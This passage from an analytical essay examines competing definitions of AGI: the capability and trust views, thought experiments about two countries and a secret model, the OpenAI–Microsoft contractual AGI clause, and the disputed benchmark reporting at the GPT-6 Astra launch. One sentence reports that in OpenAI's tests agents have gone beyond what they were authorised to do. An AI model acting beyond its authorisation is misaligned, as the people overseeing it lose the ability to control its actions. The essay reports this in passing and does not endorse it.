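Candour depends partly on ability, because a system has to distinguish what it knows from what merely sounds right. Todd thought AI did this badly in early 2026. Candour also depends on behaviour, since a model could have good information about its own uncertainty and still produce an answer. A model that is candid about one subject may not be candid about another. OpenAI reported in September that the original GPT-6 Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities in one evaluation,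 but misstating capabilities is different from guessing at facts.

This case supports the trust view more than the others do. A careful employer who tried both models for a month would give more work to the one that declined to guess, and her choice would reflect a real difference that many ability tests miss. But proponents of the capability view can account for that difference by deducting marks for wrong answers. If they do, the employer's choice is useful evidence of which model is better but doesn't make it better.

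### The same model in two countries

In real cases, the systems that people trust usually differ from the ones they don't, but a thought experiment can keep the system the same. In this thought experiment, two countries, Norland and Sorland, have identical copies of a model in identical harnesses. In tests, the model does almost all cognitive work at least as well as people do. Norland's citizens let it keep their accounts, plan their medical treatment and run most of their companies, while Sorland has banned it.

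On the capability view, the model is AGI in both countries. If trust makes a system AGI, the model is AGI only in Norland, and a copy stops being AGI when a traveller takes it out of the country. A defender of the trust view can accept this, since a Norland banknote may also stop being money at the border and nobody finds that paradoxical. Perhaps "AGI" always means "AGI for a particular society".

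That is a consistent way to use the word, but if "AGI" no longer refers to the model's ability, people in both countries will need another word for it. Suppose Sorland's parliament debates whether to lift the ban, and one member argues that the machine across the border can do almost everything a person can. Her opponents may deny it. Their dispute is about the model's ability, which is the same in both countries, and evidence from Norland would help to settle it.

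Sorland's reasons for the ban also matter. If it banned the model because the model made dangerous mistakes in Sorland's language, the ban is evidence of a gap in ability, as California's order was. If it banned the model to protect jobs, the ban suggests that its lawmakers think the model works very well, because a model that couldn't do the work wouldn't threaten jobs. A refusal to delegate can therefore be a sign of either weakness or strength in the model, and an outsider who knows only about the ban can't tell which.

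The ban also doesn't show what Sorland's citizens want, since many might gladly use the model if the law allowed it. If AGI depends on people's *willingness* to delegate, it may have arrived in Sorland even though nobody there uses the model.

The more careful version of the trust view asks what well-informed people *would* delegate after a fair trial. It gives the same answer in both countries as long as their citizens want the same things. But suppose Sorlanders would refuse even after a perfect trial, because they think only a person should sentence a criminal or comfort the dying. The model would again be AGI in one country and not in the other. To avoid that, a defender of the trust view has to ignore refusals that have nothing to do with how well the model works, which turns the view into a test of ability.

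The claim that trust causes AGI's effects fits this case much better. Norland's economy changes first because its people have given the model work. But a society that refuses to delegate can still be affected by its neighbour's decision to do so. Sorland's accountants may lose their foreign clients if Norland's firms can prepare accounts at a tenth of the old price, and Sorland's patients may travel abroad for treatment.

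### A secret model

Suppose a laboratory builds a model like Norland's and tells nobody. Twelve researchers test it for a year and find that it can do almost all cognitive work, including work its developers never trained it for. Then they turn it off and lock away the only copy.

On the capability view, the laboratory has already built AGI. If AGI requires society's trust, the same unchanged model would become AGI only some time after its release, when enough customers had stopped checking its results. That seems to date the discovery too late. A government would want to know about the model before anyone relied on it, because its capabilities would determine what might happen if someone released or stole it. Treating trust as a sign of AGI also fails here, because the public can't show trust in a model it has never heard of. A lack of delegation is therefore weak evidence that no AGI exists,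 at least while laboratories keep their best models to themselves. A milder version of this has already happened, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model that customers couldn't use.

While the secret model is switched off, it changes nothing outside the laboratory, as the causal reading predicts. But suppose the twelve researchers turn it on again and let it design its successor. If Todd and Clark are right about what kind of work AI research is, the effects could be enormous even though the public still hasn't delegated anything, because the trust of a few well-placed people would be enough. In OpenAI's tests, agents have also gone beyond what they were authorised to do, so people don't always grant the autonomy that AI systems exercise.

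Of the three readings, only the claim that trust causes AGI's effects therefore holds up, and in a weaker form. When work is hard to check, a system's effects usually depend on whether someone is willing to rely on it, but that need not be society as a whole. Trust can still indicate ability when the people deciding have seen a long record and are free to refuse. But trust does not make a system AGI, and someone who wants to know whether the locked-away model qualifies would have to ask the researchers for their test results.

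## What companies, contracts and investors have done to the definition

Unlike the twelve researchers with the secret model, OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial stake in what counted as AGI. From July 2019 to April 2026, a contract between them tied legal rights and payments to the arrival of AGI, so the wording of the definition and the choice of who applied it could be worth billions of dollars to either company.

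### From "pre-AGI technologies" to $100 billion

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed the money for computing power. It planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but not AGI itself, because building a product, the obvious way to raise money, "would mean changing our focus". The Decoder later reported that the exclusion was originally meant to keep such a powerful technology out of commercial use.

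The announcement, which Greg Brockman wrote, described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract instead repeats the Charter's standard almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. Its 36 pages became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A system that composed like Bach and proved theorems like Turing, but only when asked, would fit the announcement but lack the high autonomy the contract requires. The contract would cover a system that did most paid jobs slightly better than the people who now do them, even if it wasn't a world expert in anything.

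OpenAI gave the board of its nonprofit parent the job of deciding when a system met the definition. In late 2023 the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. VentureBeat reported that once the board decided OpenAI had attained AGI, the system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises technology companies, told VentureBeat that the nonprofit board regarded humanity as its beneficiary, and that requiring a majority of members without equity in OpenAI was a further safeguard. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual for a board to rule on something so specific but saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a possible "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

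According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. By January 2023 the company had more to lose. GeekWire reports that during Musk's trial, one of his lawyers questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a memo from that month that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

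In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a stricter test for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's account of the agreement, which neither company had disclosed. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the Charter's standard. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

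Profit is an odd measure of intelligence because it depends partly on competition. Suppose two laboratories have identical models, but one has no competitors and could earn $100 billion, while the other has to match the price of a free model and could earn nothing. Only the first laboratory's model would count as AGI. Profits also depend on how much work customers are willing to hand over, so the new condition added something like the trust view to a contract that had started with a test of ability.

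But defining AGI by profit makes sense in a contract. Microsoft's rights would end only when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors everything due to them. Meeting that condition needn't change the systems, just as paying off a mortgage ends a bank's claim on a house without changing the house. The reported wording was less clear-cut than a mortgage because it referred to the ability to earn the profits, so the companies could have argued for years over a forecast.

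Reports also conflict about how much Microsoft stood to lose. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The outlet later reported that OpenAI's board could cut off that access by deciding that AGI had arrived.

By then OpenAI needed far more money than it had planned for. Altman said at a New York Times conference that the company would "have picked a different structure" if it had expected to need such large investments and to sell products. OpenAI had introduced the clause to keep AGI out of commercial hands, but it considered dropping it so that Microsoft would keep investing after AGI. The clause was still in force in June 2025 and had become a bargaining point, with The Decoder reporting that Microsoft was refusing to approve OpenAI's restructuring until it was removed.

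### A panel, then a calendar

The companies compromised on October 28, 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration. The worry was reasonable, because verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a 2026 news report, puts the share at 20 percent. On annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would owe $10 billion, which gives it a strong incentive to find that AGI has arrived.

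Microsoft also had less to lose from a declaration of AGI than before. It would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, so it would recover part of the value of any payments it lost. It also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, subject to a limit on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology.

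The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had published no criteria for the panel and named none of its members. It also noted that both chief executives seemed to think little of the term. Nadella had said in February 2025 that it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for Microsoft to claim an AGI milestone, and in August Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". In March 2025 OpenAI had written that it no longer expected a single transforming moment and saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

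The secrecy was a defect because nobody outside the companies could judge how independent the panel would be. The vagueness was a smaller problem, since contracts often depend on vague words such as "reasonable" and work if both sides accept whoever applies them. But a ruling that settles a contract doesn't change the facts about the system. If the panel had verified AGI in 2027, payments would have stopped, and everyone else would still have wanted to know what the panel had tested.

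On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On April 27, OpenAI announced terms that didn't mention AGI (OpenAI, 2026).

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could change the terms by declaring AGI | OpenAI, if the panel agreed | Nobody |
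| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | The announcement doesn't mention them |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, except for US national security customers | Through any cloud provider |

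The payments would now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early in return for a cap on them and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's rivals. Microsoft lost its exclusive rights, but it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue, and an announcement about AGI could no longer shorten its licence.

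Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this history to support their view that a declaration of AGI gives businesses no reason to act. The two companies had strong incentives to define AGI precisely. They tried a verbal definition, a profit test and a panel, then settled for dates. But they may have dropped the AGI trigger because they expected it to matter soon. In 2019, when AGI seemed remote, neither company had much reason to object to a vague clause about it. By 2026, a dispute over that clause could have held up billions of dollars.

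### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Shortly before the launch, Altman dismissed the term again. According to Information Age, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, though he also said it was "sort of" here, or at least close. He thought declaring AGI would not matter.

On September 3, 2026, Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. He was careful to present these remarks as a feeling and a forecast. Under the previous year's terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel and might have cost Microsoft money. By September a declaration had no contractual effect, so he could talk about AGI more freely. It is impossible to tell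 whether the old clause would have kept him quiet, because Astra was also much better than its predecessor by several measures, and that alone could have prompted his remarks.

OpenAI's launch post gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%, the result with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning. It omitted the 62.7% score from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that OpenAI had changed two settings. An advance draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The 98.6% and 99.9% scores match ARC Prize's results with the more favourable harness at two levels of reasoning effort, so the published post used the highest result.

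The comparison with the previous model was more misleading than the score itself. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The difference is 92 points, but it would have been 55 if both models had used that harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without this caveat. It also says OpenAI wasn't hiding anything, because any developer can use the same settings.

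In the post, OpenAI appealed to trust as well as ability, telling users they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Besides the test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, OpenAI cited a benchmark of computer tasks it had chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. Astra scored 2.4% and Sol 22.0%, where lower is better. These results are evidence of trustworthiness if OpenAI's tests are good, but customers still had to decide whether to rely on the model. OpenAI seemed to recognise this, since at launch it left Astra switched off for large organisations until an administrator enabled it.

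Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Sol had the same score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher. OpenAI's launch table included nearly identical figures for the index, one of the broadest measures in its announcement. Astra would therefore have begun the AGI era while scoring below a rival on that measure.

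Some of the other numbers in the post then changed. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered metrics. On one test, Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. A few edits favoured competitors, including two higher scores for Anthropic's models on a medical benchmark. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, called the practice "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the result improves. They also complained that OpenAI's documentation omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test.

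OpenAI answered that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought the late changes were routine and suggested that companies say what they had revised. The changes are a good reason for independent testing, but the choice of harness matters more to the dispute about AGI.

The following Monday, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the chips that such models run on. Toby Walsh, the computer scientist who doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, told Information Age he was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but thought it was still important to OpenAI, because the company has to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI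 was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, had a more basic objection. She said nobody could establish that Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition to measure it against. OpenAI has used at least two definitions. One refers to "economically valuable work", which depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The other refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with what tools.

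### AGI as a promise

Johnson's point about economic value extends the argument of *Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper that found choices about values in definitions that look technical. If a woman who looks after her father at home without pay took a job doing the same things for strangers in a nursing home, she would earn a wage. A definition based on paid work treats the two differently, although the skills are the same. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls for more people to take part in deciding what kinds of machine intelligence to build. In OpenAI's case, two companies negotiated the operative definition in private, and the public learned of the profit test from a leak.

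Other critics worry more about what the promise of AGI lets companies do. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in large technology firms, calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments" in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. If a machine will soon cure diseases and solve climate change, objections to the electricity it uses, or to the few companies that control it, can seem petty. For example, in a 2019 post about a $1 billion investment, OpenAI said AGI should help with climate change, health care and education and give everyone the "economic freedom" to do what they find most fulfilling.

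In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why such promises last. He defines "deep hype" as prolonged overpromising based on stories that make technologies that don't yet exist seem desirable and urgent. He argues that venture capital and uncertainty reinforce each other, making regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the natural source of progress. Such promises are also hard to disprove because they concern the distant future. A disappointing chatbot can still pass for a step towards AGI, whereas hype about a phone ends when the phone disappoints its buyers.

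These critics show convincingly that the idea of AGI is useful to people who want money or freedom from regulation. It is harder to show how much the idea has changed investment or regulation. Investors might have paid for data centres anyway because customers were buying AI services, and governments might have regulated just as lightly to compete with China. Companies also don't always benefit from promoting AGI. Nadella scoffed at AGI milestones while Microsoft stood to lose rights if OpenAI reached one.

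Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told VentureBeat in 2023 that arguing about who should sit on OpenAI's board, and so decide when AGI had arrived, would "de facto legitimize the claims that AGI is possible". That was a reasonable worry for critics then, but it would now be difficult to examine the companies' claims without discussing what would make them true.

### The investor's definition

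*This is AGI* (2026), by Sequoia, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, divides the "ability to figure things out" into three parts: knowledge from a model's initial training, the ability to reason with that knowledge, and the ability to keep trying until it reaches an answer. Sequoia thinks long-running agents have supplied the third. In one of its examples, an agent looking for someone a start-up could hire runs into dead ends and changes its approach.

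This definition is based on capability but sets no threshold. It doesn't specify which things a system must figure out or how often it may fail, and a crow that works out how to open a latch has also figured something out. The definition is more useful as advice to people starting companies that agents are ready to build on. Sequoia makes money if those people build something valuable.

Sequoia's definition and the reported profit test differ in the way their backers' interests would predict. Sequoia profits when people start AI businesses now, and it chose a definition that existing systems already meet. The profit test, which nobody could pass for years, was accepted by a company that would lose its rights when AGI arrived. This is a good reason to examine both definitions closely, but it doesn't prove that either is wrong or was chosen cynically.

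A term used in marketing can still name something real. In 2019 the American phone company AT&T began to display "5G E" on phones that were using an improved 4G network. But 5G was a real technology, and critics could say exactly why AT&T's network wasn't 5G because an industry body had published the standard. AGI has no such body, so a company that announces AGI has to supply the definition itself.

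Benjamin Todd, who thinks that AGI does name something important, objects to early declarations for a different reason, which is that they make AGI seem less important. Someone who reads in September that AGI has arrived and still has the same job in December may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated, and pay less attention when a system appears that really can do almost all human work. Altman's claim that a declaration would have no significance would be astonishing under Todd's stricter definition, but it is easier to accept if the term already applies to Astra.

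Governments can stretch words too. On September 29, 2026, a US executive order told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Nobody at the September launch had called Astra a superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Under the order, the term covers even an agency's letter-sorting software, if that software legally counts as AI, although the new name doesn't change how well it works.
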